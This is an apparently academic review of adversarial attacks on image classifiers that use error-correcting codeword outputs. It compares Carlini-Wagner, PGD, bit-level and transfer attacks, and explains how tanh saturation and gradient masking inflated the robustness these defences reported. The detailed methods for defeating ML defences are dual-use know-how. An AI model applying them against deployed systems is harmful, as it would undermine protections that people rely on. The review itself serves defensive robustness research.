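Zhang and colleagues identify this as the weakness of the class-score version. They write that the scores will "likely" respond less to input changes than the logits do, which may make the attack less effective. How much the flatness of tanh affects an attack depends on how large the network's logits are.

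### How saturated are real codeword networks?

Training strongly affects the size of the logits. According to Tondi and colleagues, codeword networks usually learn with a hinge loss on the squeezed outputs, $\max(1 - C_{yi}\tanh(z_i),\ 0)$ for each bit $i$ of the correct class $y$. This loss reaches zero only when tanh is 1 or −1, which would require an infinite logit, so training always pushes the logits to grow.

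*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) applies the hinge loss directly to the logits. The loss then gives no further reward once a logit has the right sign and a magnitude of 1, where the slope of tanh is still 0.42.

Song and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards uncertain bits. When they combine it with cross-entropy, the best logit for a training image satisfies $1 + e^{-z} = \gamma z$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of the new term. The solution is about 1.3 when $\gamma = 1$, where tanh still has a usable slope, and about 10 when $\gamma = 0.1$, where tanh is almost flat. The class-score loss can therefore work much better on one network than on another with the same codewords.

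To test the effect of tanh, Philippon and Gagné ran the untargeted $L_2$ attack on the same networks with and without tanh in the class scores, using five search steps of 1,000 iterations and counting only changes of length 1.0 or less. They also ran PGD with the margin loss and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031. The table gives the accuracy after each attack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

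| Network | Carlini-Wagner, with tanh | Carlini-Wagner, without | PGD, with tanh | PGD, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, sharing layers in groups of four | 7.2% | 4.4% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| 16 bits, all separate | 30.5% | 27.0% | 41.8% | 43.7% |
| 32 bits, all separate | 23.7% | 20.9% | 34.6% | 36.9% |
| 64 bits, all separate | 19.4% | 16.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |

Removing tanh made the Carlini-Wagner attack stronger on all nine CIFAR-10 codeword networks in the experiment, by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the results were mixed. Accuracy fell from 18.7% to 15.8% on one network but rose from 11.1% to 11.9% on another.

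PGD gained nothing on most of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, and it became slightly weaker on six of them. This fits the explanation based on $c$, since PGD has no such constant and its $L_\infty$ form ignores the size of the gradient. Saturation does weaken the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only slightly on these networks. Nothing in their training pushed the logits far beyond 1, so the effect could be larger on networks trained on the squeezed outputs.

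Without tanh, however, the attack no longer compares the scores that decide the class. Suppose two codewords differ in eight positions, and seven of those logits favour the original class by 1 each while the eighth favours the target by 10. Without tanh, the target leads by 10 to 7. With tanh, the seven logits together count for about 5.3 and the eighth for only 1, so the original class wins. Removing tanh to avoid saturation therefore brings back a milder mismatch between the loss and the classification, which may be why it weakened PGD. This can't happen with the length-4 code, because its codewords differ from each other in only two positions, and tanh never changes which of two opposing logits is larger.

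*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a worse obstacle in Verma and Swami's code. The code applied a sigmoid to each output, took the logarithm, and fed the result into a softmax. The cross-entropy attack then took another logarithm. The attackers removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. With these changes, an untargeted PGD attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 20%, compared with the reported 57%. Because the attackers made all the changes together, the result shows that the final layers blocked the gradient, but not how much of this was due to saturation.

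Research on image retrieval gives independent evidence that saturation is a practical problem. A deep hashing network turns each picture into a string of bits so that a search program can find similar pictures quickly. An attack has to change those bits. The attack in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) replaces $\tanh(z)$ with $\tanh(\alpha z)$ and starts with a small $\alpha$ to get larger gradients. At $z = 6$, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 increases the slope from about 0.000025 to 0.07 without changing any bit's sign.

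### One rival at a time

The attacker can always succeed against a one-hot network by raising a single logit, because a logit has no upper limit. In a codeword network, tanh limits each output's contribution to 1, so changing a single logit by any amount cannot change a confident decision.

The number of bits that must flip is easy to calculate when all outputs are saturated. Suppose a network with the length-16 Hadamard code outputs the codeword of the original class exactly. That class scores 16 and the target 0. Each flip in one of the eight positions where their codewords differ takes 2 from the original class and gives 2 to the target. After $k$ flips the target wins if

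$$2k > 16 - 2k, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > 4$$

Four flips produce a tie at 8, and the fifth puts the target ahead by 10 to 6. Any third class scores at most 6 at that point, so it cannot interfere. In the length-32 code, the attacker has to flip nine of the sixteen bits where the two codewords differ. Philippon and Gagné give a threshold of four for codewords at distance 8, since such a code can always correct three errors. With fully saturated Hadamard outputs, four errors only produce a tie, so the attacker needs a fifth.

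Tondi and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness to changing only one or two logits at a time. They write that this is close to optimal for one-hot networks but "highly suboptimum" for other encodings, because it neglects the effect on all the other outputs. In a codeword network, this description fits the original loss better than the class-score version. The gradient of $\rho_i - \rho_t$ covers every bit in which the rival and the target differ. As long as the original class is the strongest rival, those are the eight bits that have to change to reach the target, so the class-score loss acts on all of them even though it leaves out the other classes.

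However, the gradients for those eight bits can be very uneven. If one bit has a logit of 1 and another a logit of 3, the derivatives are 0.84 and 0.02, so the first is about 43 times larger. The attack tends to flip the least saturated bit while the others barely move, then moves on to the next. Adam doesn't correct this imbalance, because it adjusts the step for each pixel and not for each output bit.

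Separate training makes the problem worse if flipping one bit does little to flip the others. Verma and Swami suggest that attacks normally benefit from correlated outputs, because the loss often changes fastest in directions that move several logits together. They suggest that separate networks reduce this benefit. Philippon and Gagné's results fit that idea. On networks whose bits share layers, the attacked images most often ended up with as many wrong bits as the minimum distance between codewords, while on fully separate networks the number was more often close to the minimum needed for an error. A shared network thus lets one change to the image flip many bits at once. These measurements don't show how long the attacks took, though.

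An attack that considers only two logits at each gradient step can still find the nearest adversarial example in principle. If the logits of a one-hot network depended linearly on the pixels, the margin loss would be convex, so it would have no misleading local minima. With a large enough $c$, its minimum would be the nearest adversarial example, and the attack would reach it, though it might zigzag between rivals on the way. With tanh in the scores, the loss is no longer convex even for linear logits. Much of the damage that Tondi and colleagues attribute to comparing two outputs at a time may therefore come from tanh saturation.

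None of these works separates the two effects by experiment. A related case suggests that aiming at all outputs together can help. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also examines a network that picks the nearest of several target vectors. Moving the output straight towards those vectors reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, compared with 18% for an attack on rescaled cross-entropy. That comparison also changes the loss, so it can't separate the two effects either.

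### Outputs without a winner

A multilabel classifier decides each label separately, so comparing its logits with each other doesn't show which labels apply. In the earlier example, the logits are $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, and labels 1, 3 and 4 apply. Subtracting 3 from each gives $(-1.0,\ -4.0,\ -2.5,\ -2.8)$, for which no label applies. The differences between the logits are unchanged, so the margin loss is the same for both outputs. No loss that depends only on these differences can distinguish the two outputs, whatever optimiser the attacker uses.

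The attacker's goal doesn't fit the original loss either. Tondi and colleagues give the example of turning a daylight picture of a car in the rain into a night picture of a car without rain. The attack must change the labels for daylight and rain but keep the label for the car, so there is no single target $t$ to put into the formula. If an attacker wants only labels 2 and 3 in the numerical example and sets $t = 2$, the loss can reach zero at $(1.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, even though all four labels apply there.

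*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) notes that most attacks assume one class per input, although many real tasks allow several. According to *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024), attacks on ordinary classifiers typically need to consider only the label with the highest confidence, whereas multilabel attacks must also deal with dependencies between labels. A softmax helps the attacker because raising the target's probability automatically lowers the others, which is not the case with separate sigmoids. A change to the image that removes one label may add or remove others, depending on what the network has learned. Experiments are needed to show how often this defeats an attack.

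Zhang and colleagues observe that a codeword network also solves a multilabel problem, since each output is a separate yes-or-no prediction. It differs from a multilabel classifier in how it decodes those outputs. A 16-bit network can produce 65,536 sign patterns but has only ten classes, so it can assign a pattern with a few wrong bits to the right class. A multilabel classifier that allows every combination of labels has no spare patterns, so a single wrong bit makes its answer wrong.

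This connection also shows how to recover a meaningful margin. Treat every possible label vector as a codeword of +1s and −1s, and let its score be the inner product with the logits. The highest-scoring vector is then always the one the classifier outputs. Its lead over the attacker's target vector is

$$2\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} |z_i|$$

where the sum runs over the labels that still differ from the target. For the example logits and a target of labels 2 and 3 only, outputs 1, 2 and 4 are wrong and the lead is $2(2.0 + 1.0 + 0.2) = 6.4$. It shrinks as any wrong output approaches its threshold and reaches zero when no wrong label remains. The attack doesn't have to list a million label vectors for a classifier with 20 labels, because this sum has at most 20 terms.

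## How much success does the attack lose against codeword networks?

The attack's measured success differs widely between the two main studies. In 2019, Verma and Swami found that the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled a 16-bit codeword ensemble on 24% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92% for an ordinary softmax network. A year later, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the same attack to reach a randomly chosen target class on 92.6% of CIFAR-10 images, although this is harder than causing any misclassification. The two studies used different networks, but much of the gap probably comes from the attack's settings.

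In an earlier paper, *Effects of Loss Functions and Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) also found signs of resistance. They trained networks to reproduce random codewords with a squared-error loss. Existing attacks, which mostly assume cross-entropy and a softmax, lost up to 99.8% of their targeted success.

### Why Verma and Swami expected robustness

Their first reason is that a softmax almost never produces an uncertain output, because it gives two classes similar probabilities only when their logits are nearly equal. Suppose two classes have logits 6 and −6, and an attacker raises the second logit to 10. The softmax then gives the second class a probability of 0.98. If each logit goes through its own sigmoid instead, the outputs are 0.9975 and 0.99995, and after normalisation the second class gets only 0.50.

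This argument concerns only the network's confidence. The network picks class 2 in both cases, so an attacker who only needs a wrong answer loses nothing. A reviewer of Verma and Swami's paper raised a different objection, that the volume of the uncertain region is irrelevant because only the position of the network's actual logits matters.

The second reason is Hamming distance. In a one-hot network with logits of 3 for the original class and −3 for the target, the two meet at zero after a combined move of length $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2$. In a 16-bit Hadamard network whose logits all have size 3, the original and target codewords differ in eight places, and the shortest move to a tie has length 8.2. For small changes, the Jacobian $J$ of the logits limits how far they can move:

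$$\|\delta z\| \le \|J\|\cdot\|\delta x\|$$

Verma and Swami report that $\|J\|$ was similar across encodings on several datasets. If so, the image must also change about twice as much in this example.

The same reviewer pointed out that repeating each output would also increase the Hamming distance. But repetition also makes the final layer more sensitive, which would seem to cancel the benefit. Extra bits help only if they don't all respond to the same change in the image. The third reason is that Verma and Swami trained separate networks for different groups of bits. Their 16-bit ensemble has four networks with four outputs each. The bits within one network apparently still share most of its layers, since on CIFAR-10 each additional bit adds only 19,625 parameters to a total of 2.3 million.

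### What the attack achieved in 2019

The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly after an untargeted attack. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | 54 | 8.2 | 8 | 7.0 |
| One-hot, sigmoids | 66 | 9.3 | 14 | 6.0 |
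| 16-bit code, one network | 79 | 42.1 | 8 | 9.9 |
| One-hot, two networks | 88 | 38.2 | 24 | 10.0 |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 100 | 92.9 | 76 | 51.5 |
| 32-bit code, four networks | 100 | 89.8 | 78 | 57.4 |
| 64-bit code, four networks | not tested | not tested | 76 | 60.1 |
| One-hot, trained on adversarial examples | 84 | 92.5 | 8 | 47.0 |

On CIFAR-10, a single network with a 16-bit code kept 8% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the same as the softmax network. Splitting a one-hot network in two raised accuracy to 24%, while combining the code with separate networks raised it to 76%. This fits the error-correction argument, which requires the bits to fail independently. However, the code may not explain the whole difference between the ensembles, because the codeword ensemble has four networks and nearly twice as many parameters as the one-hot ensemble.

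On MNIST, a single network's accuracy rose from 54% to 79% with the code, but replacing the softmax with sigmoids produced about half of that gain even without the code.

Zhang and colleagues quote the CIFAR-10 result as a fall in attack success from 100% to 29%. Verma and Swami's original table gives a fall from 92% to 24%, or to 22% with the 32-bit code. They probably attacked about 100 images, because every Carlini-Wagner figure in the table is a whole percentage even though they print three decimals. With a sample of that size, the 24% figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between code lengths is too small to interpret.

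### Why did 54% survive on an ordinary MNIST network?

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached even the hardest target class on every MNIST image. The 2019 attack was untargeted, which is easier, yet it failed on more than half of the images against a network without codewords. The rest of the column is therefore hard to trust.

PGD cut accuracy on the same kind of network to 8.2% without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Adversarial examples therefore existed for about nine images in ten, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's failures don't show that they were missing. Either its search ended too early, or Verma and Swami counted only changes below a certain size. Their paper leaves the settings to a supplement. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) uses exactly the same evaluation and lists a learning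 rate of 0.001 and ten search steps for $c$, but it gives neither the number of iterations nor a limit on distortion.

A learning rate of 0.001 could alone explain the failures. Adam moves each variable by roughly the learning rate per step. In Carlini's code, the variable $w$ behind a black pixel starts at about −7.6. Raising the pixel to a brightness of 0.1 means raising $w$ to −1.1, which takes about 6,500 steps at this rate and 650 at the more common rate of 0.01. A short run at the lower rate can therefore hardly change an MNIST image. A mid-grey pixel moves by about 0.0005 per step at that rate, so it needs only a dozen steps to change as much as the average CIFAR-10 attack requires. This would explain why the same settings worked on CIFAR-10.

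Another column of the 2019 table supports this explanation. In the "blind-spot attack", Verma and Swami multiplied all pixel values by 0.8 before running the Carlini-Wagner attack. White pixels then start at 0.8, where $w$ is about 0.7 and the pixel responds normally. With dimming, the softmax network's accuracy under attack fell from 54% to 18% on MNIST, but only from 8% to 4% on CIFAR-10. Dimming also makes the images less like the training data, which may have weakened the network. The 16-bit ensemble still classified every dimmed MNIST image correctly after the attack, so stuck pixels can't be the whole reason for its result.

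According to the supplement by Panousis and colleagues, Verma and Swami also trained the "ordinary" network on MNIST images with added random noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.3. Training with this noise can push adversarial examples further from the original images, but it can't stop an attack that has no distance limit.

With enough computation and no limit on distortion, the Carlini-Wagner attack should fool all of these networks on every image, if necessary by turning a 3 into something that looks like an 8. Unless Verma and Swami capped the distortion, their Carlini-Wagner columns therefore measure how hard the optimisation was at one setting of the attack. The attack missed many adversarial images, since on CIFAR-10 PGD reduced the 16-bit ensemble's accuracy to 51.5%, about 25 points lower than the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

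Panousis and colleagues later used the same evaluation on networks whose hidden units compete to stay active, with the winners chosen partly at random. On CIFAR-10, the one-hot version kept 86% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack and the version with a 16-bit code kept 83%, so again the code didn't help when used with just one network. The high figures may be due to the randomness, which makes gradients unreliable. One of their smaller networks was more accurate after the attack (55%) than before it (51%).

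### The bit-level attack

Zhang and colleagues started from the class-score version of the margin loss and observed that it sometimes changed one output bit while the others barely moved. Their alternative works on the logits and always pushes the bit that is furthest from its target. With $t_i$ for bit $i$ of the target codeword (+1 or −1), the bit-level attack solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 - c\cdot\min\Bigl(\min_i\, 2\,t_i z_i(x+\delta),\ \kappa\Bigr)$$

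Zhang and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the trade-off constant and $c$ for the confidence, but the roles are the same as in the original attack. They also keep its binary search.

The product $t_i z_i$ is positive when output $i$ has the sign that the target codeword requires. Each bit is a choice between two options with scores $z_i$ and $-z_i$, so $2t_iz_i$ is the margin of the option the attacker wants over the other. The attack therefore applies the Carlini-Wagner idea to each bit separately and works on the bit with the smallest margin.

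For the example logits $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ and target class 3, whose codeword is (+, +, −, −), the four leads are 4.0, −2.0, −1.0 and −0.4. The attack first raises output 2. When that output reaches −0.5, its lead equals output 3's, and the attack must then improve both. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops pushing the outputs once they all have the right sign.

The bit-level loss requires all eight differing bits to flip, but when all outputs of a 16-bit Hadamard network are saturated, five flips are enough for a targeted error. However, the loss only requires each bit to reach zero, whereas an attacker who flips fewer bits must push them far enough past zero to outweigh the unflipped ones. If all logits have size 3, the shortest move to a tie takes six of the eight bits slightly past zero and has length 8.2. Moving all eight exactly to zero also produces a tie and has length 8.5, only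 about 4% more. If all logits have size 6, the difference is about 13%.

In return, the attacker gets a usable gradient, because the derivative of $2t_iz_i$ with respect to the logit always has size 2, even where tanh is flat. With the bit-level loss, the attack also works on the hardest bit to move first, while with the class-score loss it tends to move the easiest one.

As Zhang and colleagues print the algorithm, the search also accepts any image that the network assigns to the target class, even if some output bits are still wrong, and looks for the closest such image.

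### Success at the largest budget

Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 random test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. They chose a random target class for each image, whereas the attack that broke the same defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* was untargeted. From GTSRB they used the 32 classes with the most examples and gave each a 32-bit codeword.

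The networks were versions of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, with one branch per output bit. The branches shared the first six layers, and all of them started from the weights of a single trained classifier. Verma and Swami's four networks shared no layers, so the two studies tested different defences, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

The largest budget was ten search steps of up to 2,000 iterations each. The table gives the success rate and the mean PSNR of the successful attacks.

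| Dataset | Bit-level attack on codewords | Carlini-Wagner on codewords | Carlini-Wagner on one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 93.3%, 39.0 dB | 42.3%, 39.2 dB | 81.5%, 42.5 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6%, 38.4 dB | 92.6%, 37.0 dB | 100%, 40.0 dB |
| MNIST | 72.3%, 22.4 dB | 57.6%, 20.4 dB | 78.0%, 25.3 dB |

When the network uses codewords, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to class scores falls by 39 percentage points on GTSRB, 20 on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. The bit-level attack recovers most of that loss. On GTSRB, it succeeds more often against codewords than the standard attack does against one-hot outputs.

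Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's large drop in success on GTSRB to the longer code. That is plausible, since nine saturated bits have to flip instead of five, but the dataset is harder to attack anyway. Even against the one-hot network, 18.5% of the attacks failed, compared with none on CIFAR-10.

The bit-level attack changed the images less than the Carlini-Wagner attack did on the same CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks. On GTSRB, the two attacks changed the images by about the same amount, although the bit-level attack succeeded on more than twice as many. Its success therefore didn't come from making larger changes.

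Codeword networks require larger changes than one-hot networks. PSNR is lower for the bit-level attack on codeword networks than for the standard attack on one-hot networks, by 1.6 decibels on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on MNIST and 3.5 on GTSRB. These differences correspond to changes about 20%, 40% and 50% longer, less than the doubling in the logit example above. On CIFAR-10, the typical pixel changes by 3.1 brightness steps, compared with 2.6 for one-hot networks.

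A third attack, LOTS, has no trade-off constant. It moves the attacked image's logits towards those of images from the target class. LOTS did about as well as the bit-level attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST, so an attacker didn't need a specially designed loss for the 16-bit codes. On GTSRB, however, LOTS succeeded only 42% of the time. It took about 80 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 800 for the bit-level attack and 1,000 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

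### How the budget changes the result

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller budgets. In the table, "5 × 500 from 0.0001" means five search steps of up to 500 iterations, starting with $c = 0.0001$.

| Dataset | Budget | Bit-level attack on codewords | Carlini-Wagner on codewords | Carlini-Wagner on one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 5 × 100 from 0.0001 | 40.3% | 7.0% | 25.5% |
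| GTSRB | 5 × 500 from 0.0001 | 53.3% | 11.3% | 47.5% |
| GTSRB | 5 × 500 from 0.01 | 70.6% | 20.0% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB | 10 × 2,000 from 0.1 | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 100 from 0.0001 | 69.3% | 53.6% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 500 from 0.0001 | 88.0% | 62.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 × 200 from 0.0001 | 90.6% | 79.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 × 2,000 from 0.1 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
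| MNIST | 10 × 100 from 0.001 | 29.3% | 26.0% | 1.5% |
| MNIST | 10 × 500 from 0.001 | 55.6% | 43.6% | 40.5% |
| MNIST | 10 × 1,000 from 0.001 | 64.6% | 49.0% | 66.5% |
| MNIST | 10 × 2,000 from 0.1 | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78.0% |

The search for $c$ matters as much as the number of iterations. The third CIFAR-10 row uses fewer gradient steps in total than the second (2,000 instead of 2,500), yet the Carlini-Wagner attack's success on codewords rises from 62.3% to 79%. This is because the search starts at 0.0001 and multiplies $c$ by ten at each step, so five steps reach at most 1, while ten can reach 100,000. The bit-level attack gains only 2.6 points from the same change, which fits the saturation explanation, since tanh affects only the class-score loss. On GTSRB, raising only the starting value of $c$ increased all three success rates, including from 47.5% to 61% on the one-hot network and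 from 53.3% to 70.6% for the bit-level attack.

On MNIST, which encoding looks safer depends on how many iterations the Carlini-Wagner attack runs per step. With 100 iterations, the smallest budget, the attack succeeds on 1.5% of images against the one-hot network and 26% against the codeword network, so one-hot encoding seems far more robust. The order reverses between 500 and 1,000 iterations, after which the codeword network looks more robust.

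The MNIST attacks hadn't finished even at the largest budget. All three success rates were still rising, and the 78% on a one-hot network was well below the 100% reported in 2016. Zhang and colleagues mention that high robustness is easy to reach on MNIST, which explains large distortions better than outright failures, since nothing limits the distance. The remaining gap between 72.3% and 78% could also be chance, because its standard error with 300 images per attack is about 3.5 points.

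Distortion figures at small budgets are misleading too. With the smallest GTSRB budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack on codewords has a PSNR of 48.8 decibels, compared with 41.4 for the bit-level attack (higher means less distortion), but the 48.8 figure covers only 7% of the images.

Some of the small-budget results aren't stable either. In the first version of their study, which used 100 images per dataset, Zhang and colleagues reported 29% success for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 codewords at the smallest budget. The later version reports 53.6% for the same printed settings, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two versions are much closer at the largest budget, at 96% and 92.6%. The bit-level results barely changed at either budget.

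### Does low confidence give the attack away?

Verma and Swami had also found that their codeword ensembles often gave adversarial examples a low probability, which suggests rejecting uncertain inputs. Their attack results don't show whether this would work, because an attack with $\kappa = 0$ stops at the class boundary, and an attacker who wants a confident error can raise $\kappa$.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with five search steps of 500 iterations. Before the attack, the network gave the correct class a mean probability of 0.908. The table shows the bit-level attack's results, counting only images that reached the required confidence.

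| Confidence $\kappa$ | Success | PSNR | Mean probability of target class | Mean probability of original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 38.5 dB | 0.546 | 0.194 |
| 1.5 | 87.6% | 37.5 dB | 0.824 | 0.063 |
| 2.5 | 86.3% | 37.0 dB | 0.923 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 85.1% | 36.1 dB | 0.981 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 82.7% | 35.4 dB | 0.993 | 0.001 |

At $\kappa = 5$ every logit has the right sign and a size of at least 2.5. Since $\tanh(2.5)$ is about 0.99, the output almost equals the target codeword. The target class's probability must then be close to 1, so a threshold on the highest class probability can't separate these images from clean ones. The attack's success rate drops by 5.3 percentage points, and the changes to the image are about 43% larger, or roughly 4.3 brightness steps per pixel instead of 3.

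The class-score version of the Carlini-Wagner attack can also produce confident errors, but less often. Increasing its $\kappa$ from 0 to 15, just below the maximum lead of 16, raised the mean target probability from 0.328 to 0.914 but lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 42.3%.

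## Are codeword networks more robust, or only harder for this attack?

Codeword networks are mostly harder to attack rather than more robust. Verma and Swami reported that their codeword ensemble had 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. A year later, other researchers used the Carlini-Wagner loss to reduce that to below 5%. Some later designs have held up better, mainly those that train a separate network for each output bit or combine codewords with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples).

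### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Saturation masked the gradients in distilled networks, but gradients can become useless to an attack in other ways. Numerically unstable code can turn a useful gradient into noise, and a correct gradient can be valid only over a tiny distance.

The k-winners-take-all network has this last property by design. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which outputs are largest. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image. The resulting attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

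Several kinds of result suggest gradient masking:

- Accuracy stays well above chance even when the attacker may change the image almost at will.
- A single-step attack succeeds where a many-step attack fails.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, give this as a reason to test every defence against both.
- Accuracy is higher under a larger limit on the change than under a smaller one. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so a working attack can't do worse with it.
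- Accuracy falls sharply when the attack gets more steps or more random starting points.

The last sign is the weakest. *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness* (Kim, Bargal and colleagues, 2019) points out that restarts can lower the accuracy of any deep network, because the loss always has some local minima.

A defence can pass all these checks and still fail later. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all the original papers had included attacks adapted to the defence.

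### The codeword ensemble, attacked again

Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against the $L_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$ and argued that the steep fall in the curve was evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because the ensemble was still nearly 40% accurate at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

A working attack can't leave accuracy at 40% when it may change each pixel by up to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time.

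The likely cause was the chain of sigmoid, logarithm, softmax and second logarithm described earlier. Mathematically, part of this chain cancels out, because the softmax undoes the first logarithm when that logarithm's inputs are probabilities. In the length-4 example, the class probabilities were 0.20, 0.46, 0 and 0.34. Their logarithms are −1.61, −0.78, minus infinity and −1.08, and the softmax turns these back into the original probabilities.

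The gradient is more prone to numerical error. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, which is very large when $p$ is close to zero, and backpropagating through the softmax then multiplies it by a number close to zero. The two factors cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic their product can come out as zero, infinity or noise.

Removing the unstable steps and using the margin loss inside PGD brought CIFAR-10 accuracy below 20% at $\epsilon = 0.031$. Tramèr and colleagues then ran the attack towards each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps instead of only the last. With these 45 runs per image, accuracy fell below 5%.

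In Verma and Swami's tests, the complete Carlini-Wagner attack left the 32-bit ensemble at 78% accuracy. The same margin loss worked once it compared class scores, without an unstable function in between, and was paired with a thorough search, so the loss itself was not the problem.

Experiments by Philippon and Gagné help separate the effect of the loss from that of the search. They avoided the unstable operations and attacked a 32-bit ensemble whose bits share layers in groups of four. PGD with cross-entropy left 25.5% accuracy. Keeping the last successful image, instead of the image from the last step, lowered this to 18.0%. Also replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered it to 3.3%.

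On the 16-bit version, the margin loss gave no such gain (2.0%, against 1.4% with cross-entropy). Rounding may explain why the two codes differ. If every logit has the right sign and magnitude 1, the correct class leads by at least 24 in the 32-bit code and at least 12 in the 16-bit code. After a softmax, a lead of 24 gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1, which removes the part of the cross-entropy gradient that lowers the correct class's score. With a lead of 12, the probability stays below 1 and that part of the gradient remains.

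### Networks that pick the nearest class centre

The earlier example of a network that picks the nearest target vector, also from Tramèr and colleagues, is a defence that trains with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. It produces a feature vector $g(x)$ and compares it with a fixed centre $\mu_i$ for each class:

$$\text{class} = \arg\min_i \|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2$$

A codeword network decides in much the same way. *HiER-BLS* (2026), which uses output codes to protect a network against errors in its weights, points out that all codewords of +1s and −1s have the same Euclidean length. The codeword with the largest inner product with the network's output is therefore also the nearest to it.

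The original evaluation used the negative distances as logits, applied a softmax and attacked the cross-entropy, which left 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the softmax saturated, as it does in a distilled network. Dividing the logits by a large constant had broken distillation, but here it only reduced accuracy to 18%.

The successful attack dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to one wrong centre at a time:

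$$L(x') = \|g(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is $2(g-\mu_i)$, which is zero only when the features reach the centre. Running the attack towards each class in turn at $\epsilon = 0.031$ reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. Like the bit-level attack, it has a stricter objective than necessary, since the features only have to be nearer to the wrong centre than to any other. Tramèr and colleagues left as an open exercise whether PGD with the margin loss could also bring accuracy close to 0%.

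### A test without gradients

Masked gradients don't protect a network from an attacker who never uses them. Mahmood and colleagues tested Verma and Swami's 32-bit ensemble against an attacker who could send it images and see the predicted classes. The attacker labeled some training images with its predictions and trained a substitute network on them for a transfer attack.

The strongest attack on the undefended network was a version of iterative gradient sign with momentum. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, the codeword ensemble was less accurate than the undefended network when the attacker had 25% or more of the training data, but 14 percentage points more accurate when the attacker had only 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble was 6.8 points more accurate on average.

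In a simpler test, the attacker had all the training data but couldn't query the defence. The momentum attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 38.1% for the ensemble and 38.4% for the undefended network. Against three other gradient sign attacks, the ensemble's accuracy was 10 to 13 points higher than the undefended network's. The Carlini-Wagner attack hardly transferred, as one would expect from an attack that stops at the substitute's class boundary. Accuracy was 92.3% for the undefended network and 89.4% for the ensemble, both close to their accuracy on unaltered images.

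These results fit gradient masking, because most of the ensemble's advantage disappears when the attack doesn't use its gradients. But the comparison isn't exact, because the undefended network was a much deeper ResNet56, while the ensemble used Verma and Swami's own smaller networks. Transfer attacks are also generally weak, so an accuracy of 38% is little evidence of how the ensemble would do against a better attack.

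### Random codewords with a tanh output

Saito and Roy had adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to codewords in 2018, before Verma and Swami's paper. Each class in their network has a codeword of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1. The output layer is a tanh, and the nearest codeword decides the class. Their adapted loss compares distances instead of logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Bigl(D(z(x'), t) - \min_{i\ne t} D(z(x'), i),\ 0\Bigr)$$

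Here $D$ is the Euclidean distance to a class's codeword. The table gives each version's success rate on randomly chosen target classes, with $c$ starting at 0.1. On a one-hot network, both versions always succeeded.

| Dataset | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 85.9% |
| MNIST | 0.6% | 71.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.3% | 79.8% |

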